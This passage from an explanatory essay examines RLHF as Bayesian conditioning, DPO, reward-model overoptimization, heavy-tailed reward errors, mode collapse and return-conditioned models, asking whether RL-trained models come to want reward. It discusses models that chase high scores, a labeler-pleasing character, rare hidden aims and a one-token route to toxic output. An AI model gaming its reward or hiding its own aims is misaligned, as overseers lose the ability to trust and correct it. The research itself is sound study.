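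These results support the conclusion less directly than the argument suggests, because the collapse in the plain runs does not confirm the theoretical result. That result concerns rewards with a single best response, whereas the plain runs gave a reward of 1 to any text that passed and 0 to any that failed. Many different texts would have earned a 1, so a varied model could also have been optimal. The collapse must have come from the way training reached the optimum, presumably by strengthening whichever passing texts the model happened to write early on.

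In the same experiment, Khalifa and colleagues also tested Ziegler and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. It collapsed, with two sentences accounting for 7,978 of its 10,000 very positive samples. The target for that run was highly varied, since it kept passing texts in the same proportions as GPT-2. This holds for any value of β, because a yes-or-no reward multiplies the probability of every passing text by the same factor. The run therefore failed to approximate a good target. Korbak and colleagues say one advantage of the Bayesian view is that it separates such failures from those in which the target itself is wrong. But the run also shows that a KL penalty does not guarantee output as varied as the target.

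Reinforcement learning does not always degenerate without a KL penalty. In a run that RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes as healthy, researchers trained OLMo-2-7B, an open base model, for about a million episodes with β set to zero, using rewards that a program could check. The reward climbed, while the divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated. These measurements don't show how much variety remained in the model's outputs, but a model that had collapsed into repetition would probably not have kept improving.

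The other half of the argument also needs qualification, because generative distributional control works imperfectly. It raised the share of biographies about women from 7.4% to about 36%, short of the 50% target. When Khalifa and colleagues required every biography to be about a scientist and half to be about women, 75% were about scientists and 29% about women.

The method's training procedure also closely resembles reinforcement learning, though its objective is not to maximize reward. The model writes texts, the algorithm gives each one a weight, and training makes heavily weighted texts more probable. The weight, which resembles a reward, is P(x)/π(x), where P(x) is the target probability before division by Z. Korbak and colleagues show that the method does not maximize the average weight. That average is Σ π(x) P(x)/π(x), which equals Σ P(x) for every model that can write all the target's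 texts, so there is nothing to maximize. They still improved the method with a standard reinforcement learning technique, subtracting the average weight from each text's weight. With small batches, the improved version needed a million samples to get the word "amazing" into half of its texts, and the original never reached that level.

### Putting the penalty into the reward

Someone who prefers the language of reinforcement learning can reply that the penalized objective is still a reward to be maximized. The penalty simply becomes part of the reward:

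r′(x) = r(x) + β [log π0(x) − log π(x)].

The average of r′ is exactly the penalized objective. Korbak and colleagues accept this but say it only redescribes the objective and gives no reason for choosing r′. They also point out that r′ is an unusual reward because it depends on the model. A response's reward falls as the model becomes more likely to produce it.

In the three-response example with β at 1 and r(x) equal to the log probability of approval, C begins with a modified reward of −0.11 and A with −1.61, so training shifts probability from A towards C. This shift lowers C's modified reward and raises A's. At the optimum, all three responses have a modified reward of −1.17, which is log Z, and no further shift would increase the expected modified reward. An objective that looks like reward maximization can therefore have a mixture of responses as its optimum.

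In practice, RLHF can be treated as ordinary reinforcement learning even though its reward changes with the model. Korbak and colleagues show that the extra term in the gradient averages to zero, leaving a standard reinforcement learning update, and developers do feed r′ to PPO and run it as usual. The same computation can therefore be described as Bayesian conditioning, which better explains why the optimum is varied, or as reinforcement learning, which more directly describes what the training program does. The older argument's premise that reinforcement learning aims to maximize reward still holds in a modified form, since the training maximizes reward minus a penalty. The choice of description has no bearing on whether the trained model adopts that aim.

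### Direct preference optimization

The formula also led to a way of training on human preferences with no reinforcement learning at all. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began by solving it for the reward:

r(x) = β log [π\*(x)/π0(x)] + β log Z.

Computing Z is impractical because it requires a sum over all possible responses. But only the difference between two rewards affects the predicted preference, and Z cancels out of it. If w is the response the labeler preferred and l the one the labeler rejected, the model π implies that the labeler would choose w with probability

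σ(β log [π(w)/π0(w)] − β log [π(l)/π0(l)]),

where σ is the function that turns log odds into a probability. Training minimizes minus the logarithm of this probability over a fixed collection of labeled pairs. Each update makes w more probable and l less probable, and it does so more strongly when the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round.

If training has doubled the probability of w and halved that of l, the implied probability that a labeler would choose w is 80% when β is 1, but only 53% when β is 0.1. To reach 80% with β at 0.1, training would have to increase the ratio of w's probability to l's by a factor of about a million. A small β therefore leads to large changes in what the model writes, as it does in RLHF.

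In tests on models with up to six billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that the method controlled sentiment better than PPO and did at least as well on summaries and single-turn dialogue. It became the basis of a family of training methods, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) still identifies the formula for π\* as the method's key idea.

Direct preference optimization is better evidence for the second half of the double dissociation than generative distributional control is. The model writes nothing during training and receives no scores. It learns from a fixed set of examples, much as it does in pretraining, yet the ideal end point is the same as in RLHF. So if reinforcement learning tends to produce models that want reward and direct preference optimization does not, the difference must come from how the two methods reach that shared end point, for instance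 from the practice reinforcement learning gives a model at finding text that scores well.

### What the optimum leaves open

Solving the formula for the reward shows that any fine-tuned model that can write the same texts as its starting model is exactly optimal for some KL-penalized reward, however its developers trained it. That reward, before the penalty, is β log [π(x)/π0(x)]. For example, a model that learned to talk like a pirate by predicting pirate stories exactly maximizes a KL-penalized reward for pirate talk. So even exact optimality doesn't show that a system wants reward.

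In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Tomasz Korbak (2024) describes RLHF as a special case of distribution matching, which he calls strictly more general. Distribution matching does allow a choice of divergence, and it lets a user ask directly for half of the biographies to be about women. But RLHF could aim at the same target if the user worked out the right β. A reward of 1 for each biography of a woman, with β at about 0.4, gives the required factor of 12.5.

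The Bayesian description is similarly limited in what it implies about aims. Conditioning on approval favours the kinds of author that tend to win it, including a character who writes to please the labelers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a character writes 1% of the starting model's responses, and that labelers approve each of its responses with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.3. If the reward is the log probability of approval, the character's share of the target distribution rises to about 3% with β at 1 and to 99.8% with β at 0.1. A model trained to the second target would still be a conditioned predictor of text, as Korbak and colleagues describe, but nearly everything it wrote would come from a character trying to score well.

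## Where the conditioning account fails in practice

The proof that RLHF has a Bayesian posterior as its optimum describes the end of an ideal training run, and laboratories trained their assistants under very different conditions. In the ideal run, the KL coefficient β matches the strength of the evidence, training continues until no further improvement is possible, the model tries every response worth trying, and the network can represent any distribution over responses.

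### A thousand updates on the same evidence

Anthropic trained its first assistants with an extremely small KL penalty. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) reports a coefficient β of 0.001. As janus pointed out, on the Bayesian reading this means updating on the same evidence a thousand times.

The reward was the reward model's raw score. Suppose one response scores 0.01 points higher than another, which gives it a 50.25% chance of being preferred. With β at 1, the target distribution raises the odds of the first response over the second by 1%. With β at 0.001, it multiplies those odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is a far larger update than any sensible reasoner would make from a nearly even preference.

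The penalty also had little influence on the run. Bai and colleagues report that the divergence from the starting model typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty typically deducted at most about 0.1 points. If two responses differed by 0.1 points, labelers would prefer the higher-scoring one 52.5% of the time. The researchers thought the penalty might be "wholly unnecessary". If so, the model must have stayed near its starting point mainly because training moved it in small steps and then stopped.

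### Unfinished training

janus's second objection was that training stops long before it reaches the optimum. Developers often stop a run once the divergence reaches a chosen value. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that this can happen too early, because in its experiments ordinary RLHF first moved too far from the starting model and then came part of the way back.

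The square-root relation between reward and KL divergence comes from these unfinished models. Bai and colleagues found it in models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Their explanation, which does not involve an optimum, is that doubling a small change to the model's probabilities doubles the gain in reward but quadruples the divergence. The divergence is at its minimum when the trained and original models are identical, so it grows at first with the square of the change. Reward therefore grows with the square root of the divergence as long as the changes remain small.

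This covers what the bell-curve derivation leaves out, since that derivation applies only to ideal end points. Whether the changes are small depends on whether they are measured per response or per token. At a divergence of 20 nats, the model's typical response is hundreds of millions of times more probable than it was before. Over 200 tokens, that averages only a tenth of a nat per token.

Bai and colleagues also speculated that training may behave much like rejection sampling from the starting model, which would support the conditioning account. Experiments at OpenAI soon gave a reason to doubt this.

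### True reward and proxy reward

A reward model only approximates what people want, and asking people to check the language model at every stage of training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model came from the InstructGPT project and had six billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked the scores from both reward models.

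The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, reached a peak and fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

d(a − b log d)

under reinforcement learning, where a and b are constants fitted to the data. They also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. There the gold score followed d(a − bd). They chose this second formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

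Taken literally, the formula for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), so the whole gain is lost at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak, whatever the values of a and b. Larger proxies had a smaller b, which put the peak at a higher divergence. The size of the language model mattered less, since models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

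Bai and colleagues had found a similar gap with real human labels. They divided their comparisons in two, trained a separate reward model on each half, and optimized language models against the first. The two reward models gave similar scores early in training, but later the second gave lower scores than the first. This gap may understate the problem, since the two reward models could share mistakes.

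Random noise in the proxy would not by itself make the gold score fall. If the proxy score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, responses with higher scores would still be better on average, though the difference in quality would be smaller than the difference in scores. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to text unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary responses that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

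Overoptimization is compatible with the conditioning account, because conditioning on a flawed score yields a flawed model even when the conditioning is exact. Best-of-n sampling overoptimizes too, although it only selects among the starting model's own responses. So do direct preference optimization and related methods, which involve no reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits the direct methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

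A different result from Gao and colleagues does count against the literal version of the account. A posterior of the kind Korbak and colleagues describe maximizes reward minus the penalty, so it has the highest average reward of any model at the same divergence from the starting model. Best-of-n with n = 1,000 reaches a divergence of only about 5.9 nats, and reinforcement learning needed far more divergence to achieve a similar improvement. The models along the reinforcement learning runs therefore cannot have been posteriors, because they had changed in ways that did not increase their reward.

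Gao and colleagues ran these experiments without an explicit KL penalty. When they added one, the model earned more proxy reward at a given divergence, which suggests that the penalty brought it closer to the posterior. But the gold score at a given divergence did not change, so the gap between the two scores widened, and the penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping earlier. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO's own limit on each update seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and they do not know why.

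How much divergence is worthwhile depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified case in which the quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M labeled comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the average gain in true quality cannot exceed

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

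where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Even if p is 1, the limit stops rising with K at 8.7 nats for 3,000 comparisons and at 13.3 nats for 300,000. A hundred times as much data thus raises the largest possible gain by only about 24%.

In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted relationship explained 97 to 99% of the variation. But the optimization methods were best-of-n and directly tilting the starting model's probabilities towards high scores, not PPO. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the extra divergence from the starting model that reinforcement learning produces.

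### Errors that a KL penalty cannot contain

Developers use the KL penalty partly to keep the model where the reward model's scores can be trusted. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail completely if the errors in those scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

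Suppose the reward model overrates one kind of response by t points, and the starting model writes such a response with probability 1/t³. If training raises that probability to 10/t, the average reward rises by about 10 points, however large t is. The table shows the divergence this requires. The last column shows the divergence required if the starting probability is instead e⁻ᵗ, which makes large errors much rarer.

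| Size of error, t | New probability | KL if starting probability is 1/t³ | KL if starting probability is e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 10.0 nats |

In the last row, 999 responses in 1,000 are as good or bad as before, so the true quality has hardly changed. Yet the average reward is 10 points higher, and with heavy tails the penalty is almost zero. If there were no limit to the size of the errors, the penalized objective would have no maximum, and Z, the total in the formula for the posterior, would be infinite, so there would be no posterior to approximate. Real models write texts of limited length, which keeps Z finite, but a few enormous errors could still make up most of it.

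Exact conditioning would not solve the problem. Kwa and colleagues consider accepting only responses that score above a threshold, when the errors in the score are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the accepted responses falls back to that of the starting model, because errors account for nearly all the extreme scores.

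Present reward models probably do not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score 30,000 random strings and 16,000 texts written by a Llama language model. Most of the scores looked close to a bell curve, though one model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring string they found 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so it does not rule out larger errors.

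Kwa and colleagues show that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound, weakening the KL penalty lets true quality rise without limit. But Gao's gold scores fell, and they suspect this was because the errors there depended on quality. They give an example of how such dependence can do damage even when errors average zero at every level of quality. If a reward model makes large errors only on mediocre responses, the very highest scores will all go to mediocre responses. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

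### Lost variety

Under the formula for the posterior, two responses with equal reward keep the relative probabilities they had in the starting model. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that once a model trained by reinforcement learning finds one way to score well, it often sticks with that one and neglects others that may be just as good.

In Anthropic's training, Bai and colleagues observed that many of their early models gave the same exaggerated replies to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. They reported no measured comparison, and they attribute the repetition to too much optimization for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. The pattern is weak evidence against the formula, because with β at 0.001 even a tiny advantage in score would make the ideal model repeat itself. Khalifa's run with a yes-or-no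 reward is better evidence, because it collapsed even though its target was diverse at any β.

Limited exploration is one likely cause. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the responses it writes. InstructGPT had about eight attempts at each prompt, so a response it would write 1% of the time had only an 8% chance of appearing at all. Experience with other prompts may help, but the same limit applies to any rare kind of response. Reinforcing the good responses that do appear makes the others even rarer. A small β makes this worse because the target may then consist mostly of responses the starting model would almost never write.

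The direction of the divergence is another possible cause. Hubinger and colleagues note that pretraining makes a model spread its probability widely, so it sometimes writes things nobody would say. RLHF penalizes the model for writing things people would not approve of, and the model can avoid most of that penalty by writing only some of the things they would approve of.

This would not matter if training reached the exact optimum, but Korbak and colleagues note that the posterior may lie outside the set of distributions a network can represent. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why a small β encourages collapse in that case. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a network can represent only two candidate models. A varied model passes a yes-or-no test 95% of the time and is 1 nat from the starting model. A repetitive one always passes and is 6 nats away. The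 penalized reward is the pass rate minus β times the distance. With β at 0.02, the varied model scores higher, 0.93 to 0.88. With β at 0.001, the repetitive model scores higher, 0.994 to 0.949. As β shrinks, a slight advantage in passing the test can outweigh a greater loss of variety.

*ARMOR* (2026) measured the divergence between the trained model and the starting model in both directions during reinforcement learning. Raising the penalty weight β sharply reduced the divergence that the penalty measures. The reverse divergence, which is large when the trained model no longer writes things the starting model would, fell much more slowly. A model can therefore look close to its starting point by the usual measure after losing much of its range.

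Researchers disagreed in 2025 and 2026 about whether the KL penalty prevents collapse or contributes to it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the ideal model cannot collapse, because every response the starting model could write keeps some probability. The proof is correct, but the guarantee is weak in practice because that probability may be one in a billion. GX-Chen and colleagues titled their 2026 conference paper *KL-regularized reinforcement learning is designed to mode collapse*, which *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) cites.

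*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the direction of the KL divergence. Computing the opposite direction exactly is impractical, so the paper approximates it within small groups of sampled responses. But even with the usual direction, the optimal model can have more than one peak. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a reward for which the ideal KL-penalized model exactly reproduces a distribution with two peaks. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty works against. It proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by the outcome's probability, so that common outcomes lose their advantage.

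These analyses point to two separate sources of collapse. When β is small and rewards differ, the ideal model is repetitive. When many responses earn the same reward, the ideal model is varied, but a limited network learning from its own samples may not learn it. A larger β can help in both cases, but it can also reduce accuracy. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty preserves variety if the starting model is reasonably capable, but lowers accuracy in training. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a coefficient of 0.04 delayed the collapse of a mathematics model, but the model was considerably less accurate than one trained with the paper's own method. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) omits the penalty. So a KL penalty need not cause collapse, but one of the usual strength may not prevent it.

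### The RLHF conditioning hypothesis

Hubinger and colleagues propose the *RLHF conditioning hypothesis*, which holds that a model after RLHF is still a predictor, now predicting text under some particular condition, rather than an agent that works to obtain high reward. The hypothesis concerns how the model generalizes to new situations, so it could be true even if training stopped far short of the posterior. They call it plausible but uncertain.

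Developers can try to make a predictor safe by choosing a reward that selects a safe condition, but they have no reason to expect an agent to give up its goal when the condition changes. Even with a predictor, the reward may not determine the condition. Training for helpfulness might equally select "this is a very helpful AI" or "this is an AI pretending to be helpful".

The conditioning hypothesis could fail in two ways. A pretrained model contains machinery for predicting people who pursue goals, and fine-tuning might put that machinery in direct control of the output while discarding the rest of the predictor. Alternatively, the condition might be so complicated that the network could more simply represent an agent that has a simple goal and works out what earns reward. Continuing some pretraining during fine-tuning, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, should make the first failure less likely,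 because the model must still predict ordinary text.

One objection is that developers often stop training early and hardly use the KL penalty. Hubinger and colleagues reply that stopping at a given divergence is an implicit KL penalty, and they cite Gao's finding that an explicit penalty brought no extra true reward. They do not claim that the proof by Korbak and colleagues covers implicit penalties, and they regard such proofs as only suggestive about practice. They also acknowledge that the explicit penalty must have produced a different model, since it earned more proxy reward.

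The reply shows that a model may remain close to its starting point without an explicit penalty, but this closeness is weak evidence about how the model generalizes. In the table of heavy-tailed errors, a response that the starting model would write once in a trillion attempts came to appear once in a thousand, with a divergence of 0.02 nats. A model could therefore have a small divergence even if it acted on an aim of its own in rare situations and was an ordinary predictor nearly all the time.

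Evidence that a trained model seeks reward would not by itself refute the conditioning hypothesis, because a predictor can portray a character who seeks reward. A fair test has to fix the condition in advance. Researchers could produce text that meets the condition by rejection sampling from the starting model, with the reward model as the filter. If the trained model, in situations unlike its training, regularly did things that almost never appeared in the filtered text, it would not be the starting model under that condition. Even stronger evidence against the hypothesis would be a model that worked towards high scores in every kind of document, including those with no assistant in them, where a predictor should write something else.

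The coin-flip experiment that Marks and colleagues ran on Claude comes close to testing the conditioning account. A predictor that had learned only that the Assistant dislikes a task would have no reason to expect a fair coin to land the Assistant's way. Yet the trained model favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, and its base model did not. The account can still explain this result if training conditioned the model on something like "a story in which events go the Assistant's way". But that condition was proposed after the result was known, and the preference it explains was for pleasant tasks, not for reward.

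## Models that take the desired reward as an input

Training with a KL penalty conditions a model on reward only in the ideal case, and it does so by changing the weights. A more literal method is to put the score in the model's input and train the model to predict the behaviour that earned it. To get good behaviour later, the user supplies a high score. A model trained this way, called a return-conditioned model, receives a number for the reward at every step, whereas InstructGPT's input during training never included the reward. Return-conditioned models are therefore a useful test of whether becoming skilled at earning reward also makes a model desire it.

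### How the training works

Suppose a robot is learning to cross a room and collect objects on the way. The developers first record many runs, good and bad. They then label every step with the total reward from that step to the end of the run, which researchers call the return-to-go. If a run of four steps earned rewards of 0, 2, 0 and 3, the labels are 5, 5, 3 and 3.

Next, they train a network to predict the recorded action from the label and the situation, or from the whole history so far. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, write the objective as

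maximize Σ log π(a | s, ω),

where a is the action the robot took, s is the situation it was in, and ω is the outcome that followed. This is the log loss of language model pretraining with the sign reversed, applied to actions instead of tokens.

The developers use the trained network by giving it a high label, say 5, and letting it act. In the Decision Transformer, the best-known version of the method, the program subtracts each reward from the label when the robot receives it. After a reward of 2, the label becomes 3, the amount still requested.

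When a run scores 1, the network learns to reproduce it when given 1 as the desired reward. The loss doesn't favour high desired rewards over low ones. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a low score makes the actions behind it less probable.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the idea in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (2019). The name comes from swapping the input and the output. Many standard algorithms take an action and predict the reward, while this one takes the reward and predicts the action. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a simple form of the loss for actions that are numbers, such as the force a motor applies:

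‖a − π(s, r)‖²,

the squared distance between the recorded action and the network's output for situation s and reward r. The input can also include the number of steps in the run, so that a user can ask for a certain score within a certain time. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, built the first working version and found it competitive with standard algorithms on some tasks.

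Chen and colleagues introduced the Decision Transformer in 2021. It uses GPT's architecture and treats a run as a sequence of returns, situations and actions, much as a language model treats a document as a sequence of tokens. To people thinking about GPT-3, it looked like evidence that prediction could replace reinforcement learning even in the tasks researchers had developed it for.

### How well it works

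Most tests use offline reinforcement learning, in which the learner gets a fixed record of behaviour and cannot try anything new during training. Emmons and colleagues compared several methods on simulated robots that run or hop. Scores are scaled so that random movement gets 0 and an expert policy gets 100. The last column shows an ordinary method, Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which estimates the value of each action and passes value back from later steps to earlier ones.

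| Recorded behaviour | Copy every run | Copy the best tenth | Decision Transformer | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.9 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 10.1 |
| Practice runs of varying quality | 26.9 | 59.7 | 62.0 | 77.1 |
| Moderately skilled | 56.9 | 58.1 | 61.4 | 65.5 |
| Moderately skilled and expert | 71.7 | 104.3 | 100.8 | 99.1 |
| Average | 39.6 | 56.2 | 57.0 | 63.0 |

The Decision Transformer scored much higher than copying every run and somewhat lower than CQL. It scored about the same as a much cruder method that discards nine runs in ten and copies the rest. Emmons and colleagues also trained a plain two-layer network to predict actions from the situation and a reward label. That network averaged 54.7, so the transformer architecture contributed little here.

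They then looked at how their network used the label. One set of recordings came from a moderately skilled walking policy and an expert one. When they requested a score of 100, the network earned about 70, and when they requested 110, it earned about 105. Whatever score they requested, it reproduced one of the two skill levels in the data. Emmons and colleagues conclude that the network was in effect imitating a subset of the recordings, even though no one had filtered them. They had to tune the requested score separately for each task, with values from 40 to 110.

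The method also has trouble combining parts of different runs. Suppose one recorded run through a maze goes from the entrance to a junction and then into a dead end, for a reward of 0. Another starts in a side room, passes the same junction and reaches the exit, for a reward of 1. No run goes from the entrance to the exit. A method that passes value back from later positions to earlier ones will assign a high value to the junction, and then to the entrance because it leads there. A return-conditioned model is trained on the entrance only with a label of 0, so a request for 1 there is unlike anything in its training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook with a chapter on the Decision Transformer and its successors, calls this stitching problem their central limitation.

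In a set of mazes designed to test stitching, the Decision Transformer reached the goal in about 20% of attempts. Emmons and colleagues trained a simple network with the destination as the label instead of the reward, and it reached the goal in 53.5%. That roughly matched the published result for CQL, although they got only 11.4% when they tried to reproduce that result. They suspect that a location helps the network generalise because nearby places require similar routes, whereas the number 1 contains no information about where to go. To use this method, somebody has to know which location earns the reward.

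Which of these methods works best depends on both the task and the data. Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023), in *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, found that the Decision Transformer needed more data than CQL but did better when rewards were rare and the recordings were poor. CQL did better when poor recordings came from a highly random environment.

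### The claim about random data

janus's essay on simulators used the Decision Transformer to argue that a predictor need not be limited to the ability of whatever it learned from. The essay called it a "supreme counterexample" to that assumption, because it could achieve leading results in offline reinforcement learning "despite being trained on random trajectories".

One of the researchers behind the comparison above replied that this was untrue. Its developers had used random data only for a toy problem, and when Emmons and colleagues trained it on random data from the running robots, it scored 3.9, compared with 100.8 when the data included expert runs. The researcher also disputed the claim that models like GPT led in games. A large Decision Transformer trained on many Atari games had done worse than a variant of Q-learning trained on a single game, and the Decision Transformer's developers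 had said they were not aiming for mastery. janus thanked the researcher and promised to correct the essay.

The original experiments support the correction, with a small addition. Chen and colleagues used random data in two toy problems. In the first, a model learned from random walks on a small network of points and then found shortest paths when asked for the highest return. In the second, an agent had to pick up a key in one room to open a door in a later one. The Decision Transformer learned this from random play far better than CQL did, but so did a model that copied the most successful runs. The leading results came from training on recordings of partly or fully trained policies. janus had mistakenly combined the random data from the toy problems with the leading results from these other experiments.

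The 4% figure may be too low. Emmons and colleagues ran the random-data tests with the default settings of the Decision Transformer's published code, but took the expert-data score from its developers, who had presumably tuned it. Better settings would have had to raise the random-data score a great deal to support the claim, and CQL, which scored 10.1, did not learn to run well from random data either.

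The method works on the toy problems because random behavior sometimes solves them. If a shortest path takes six steps with three choices at each, a random walk finds it about once in 729 attempts, and a modest record of random walks will contain it several times. If running well takes even 20 correct choices with four options each, a random run gets them all right about once in a trillion attempts. No record will contain such a run, so the model has no example of behavior that earns a high reward.

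janus's broader point partly survives. Emmons and colleagues also trained models on random movement with the state that the system later reached as the label. A simulated robot arm trained this way opened a door to the requested position 95.8% of the time, which random movement would seldom do on purpose or otherwise. The same method succeeded in only 14.8% of attempts at turning a valve with a claw. A predictor can thus outperform the behaviour it learned from when that behaviour, taken together, shows how to get from place to place.

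### Scores attached to text

*Quark* (2022), by Ximing Lu and colleagues, applies this method to language, using passages of text instead of runs. It adds a few tokens to a model's vocabulary, each standing for a level of reward. The model writes continuations of many prompts, a scoring program rates them, and the developers sort them into equal-sized bands from worst to best. They put the token for each continuation's band in front of its prompt and train the model to predict the continuation, with a KL penalty. The model then writes new continuations from prompts that start with the best band's token, and the developers add these to the old ones and sort the whole collection again.

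Lu and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 less toxic. When the original model continued each harmless prompt 25 times, it wrote something toxic at least once for about half the prompts. After training, when the model was given the best token, that fell to fewer than one prompt in 20. PPO did almost as well with the same scoring program. So text-labelling and reinforcement learning can produce similar behaviour when the labelled model is asked for the highest reward.

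Korbak, Shi and colleagues moved the labels into pretraining in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They trained 124-million-parameter models, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.3 billion tokens. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code, and they put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it depending on whether the score passed a threshold. They tried this against toxic language, personal information, and code that broke Python's style guide. When they used the trained models, they put the "good" marker at the start.

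The labels reduced unwanted text by up to a factor of ten compared with ordinary pretraining, both with no prompt and with prompts chosen to provoke it. The models kept most of their general ability. Pretraining normally and applying the same feedback afterwards worked much less well. Among the methods that Korbak and colleagues compared, the labels gave the best balance of good behaviour and ability. They also let the model learn whatever true and useful things the bad text contains, which deleting that text would prevent.

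The model also learns to write the bad text. Anyone who can put the "bad" marker in front of a prompt can ask for it without a jailbreak or further training. One token makes the same change from polite to obscene that took a whole training run in OpenAI's accident with the flipped sign.

### Skill at scoring without a desire for reward

These models settle one narrow part of the dispute over reward maximizers by showing that a model can represent reward and earn a lot of it without wanting it. A return-conditioned model can earn a high reward, and it has some internal representation of reward, since it responds to the label. Yet if the label specifies a low score, the model produces low-scoring behaviour by the same process. (The experiment with two walking policies shows that its control over the score may be crude, but this applies to high and low scores alike.) An observer who saw the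 model only with high labels might wrongly conclude that it wanted reward, and could discover the mistake by giving it a low label.

A return-conditioned model also fails Ngo and colleagues' test for having a goal, because the test requires a model to favour an outcome consistently and here the user chooses the outcome. In janus's terms, the model is the simulator, its behaviour for a given return is a character, and the prompt is a number.

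The example shows that a system can be good at getting reward without wanting it. It doesn't show what reinforcement learning produces, because these models learned by prediction, whereas a policy trained only towards high scores has had no practice at producing low ones on request. It is therefore unclear how far the example applies to assistants, and someone who accepts it can still believe that PPO tends to produce models that want reward.

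A defender of the older argument might also reply that the relevant system is the model together with its label. If a company fixes the label at its maximum and hides it from users, the combined system will pursue high scores in every situation, and whether the network itself has that goal may seem unimportant. The reply has some force, since people interact with the combined system and not the network alone. But the combined system still chooses its actions differently from a reward maximizer, and the difference is clear in games of chance.

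### When the score depended on luck

Suppose a game offers two actions. Action A always gives a reward of 1. Action B gives 10 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise, so its average reward is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10 = −8. Anyone who wants a high average reward will choose A.

A return-conditioned model instead estimates how often each action went with the requested return:

P(action | return) ∝ P(action) × P(return | action).

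When the request is for 10, the second factor is 0 for A and 0.1 for B. The model therefore chooses B every time, even if B made up only one in a thousand of the recorded actions. It then loses 10 in nine games out of ten. More data would not help, because B is the only action ever followed by a return of 10. If the program subtracts the loss from the label, the request becomes 20, which no recorded game has achieved.

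Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, made the point with a similar gamble that has three actions. They also tested the problem in the puzzle game 2048 and in Connect Four against an opponent who plays partly at random. They proved that a model of this kind can reliably achieve a requested outcome only if that outcome doesn't depend on luck in the environment. In the same year, Brandfonbrener and colleagues showed that return-conditioned learning finds the best policy only under stronger assumptions than value-based methods need, including that the environment is nearly deterministic.

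In a game without chance, the actions alone determine the return, so behaviour that once scored 10 will score 10 again. This may explain some of the method's early success. Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) observe in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* that the benchmarks where these models did so well were mostly deterministic. They attribute the models' errors in less predictable settings to predicting actions and events as a single sequence, which confuses the policy's contribution to the return with the world's. They worry particularly about driving, where a record of fast journeys will contain many in which the driver pulled out and the other car happened to give way. A model asked for a fast journey will also pull out, as if the other car were certain to give way.

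Paster and colleagues fix this by grouping similar runs and labeling each with its group's average return, so that luck cancels out. In the two-action game, every A would get the label 1 and every B the label −8, so asking for the highest label would select A. In *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues also object that these methods largely ignore chance, and they add a second network that estimates the long-run value of actions. Both fixes bring back an estimate of expected reward, which upside-down reinforcement learning was meant to avoid.

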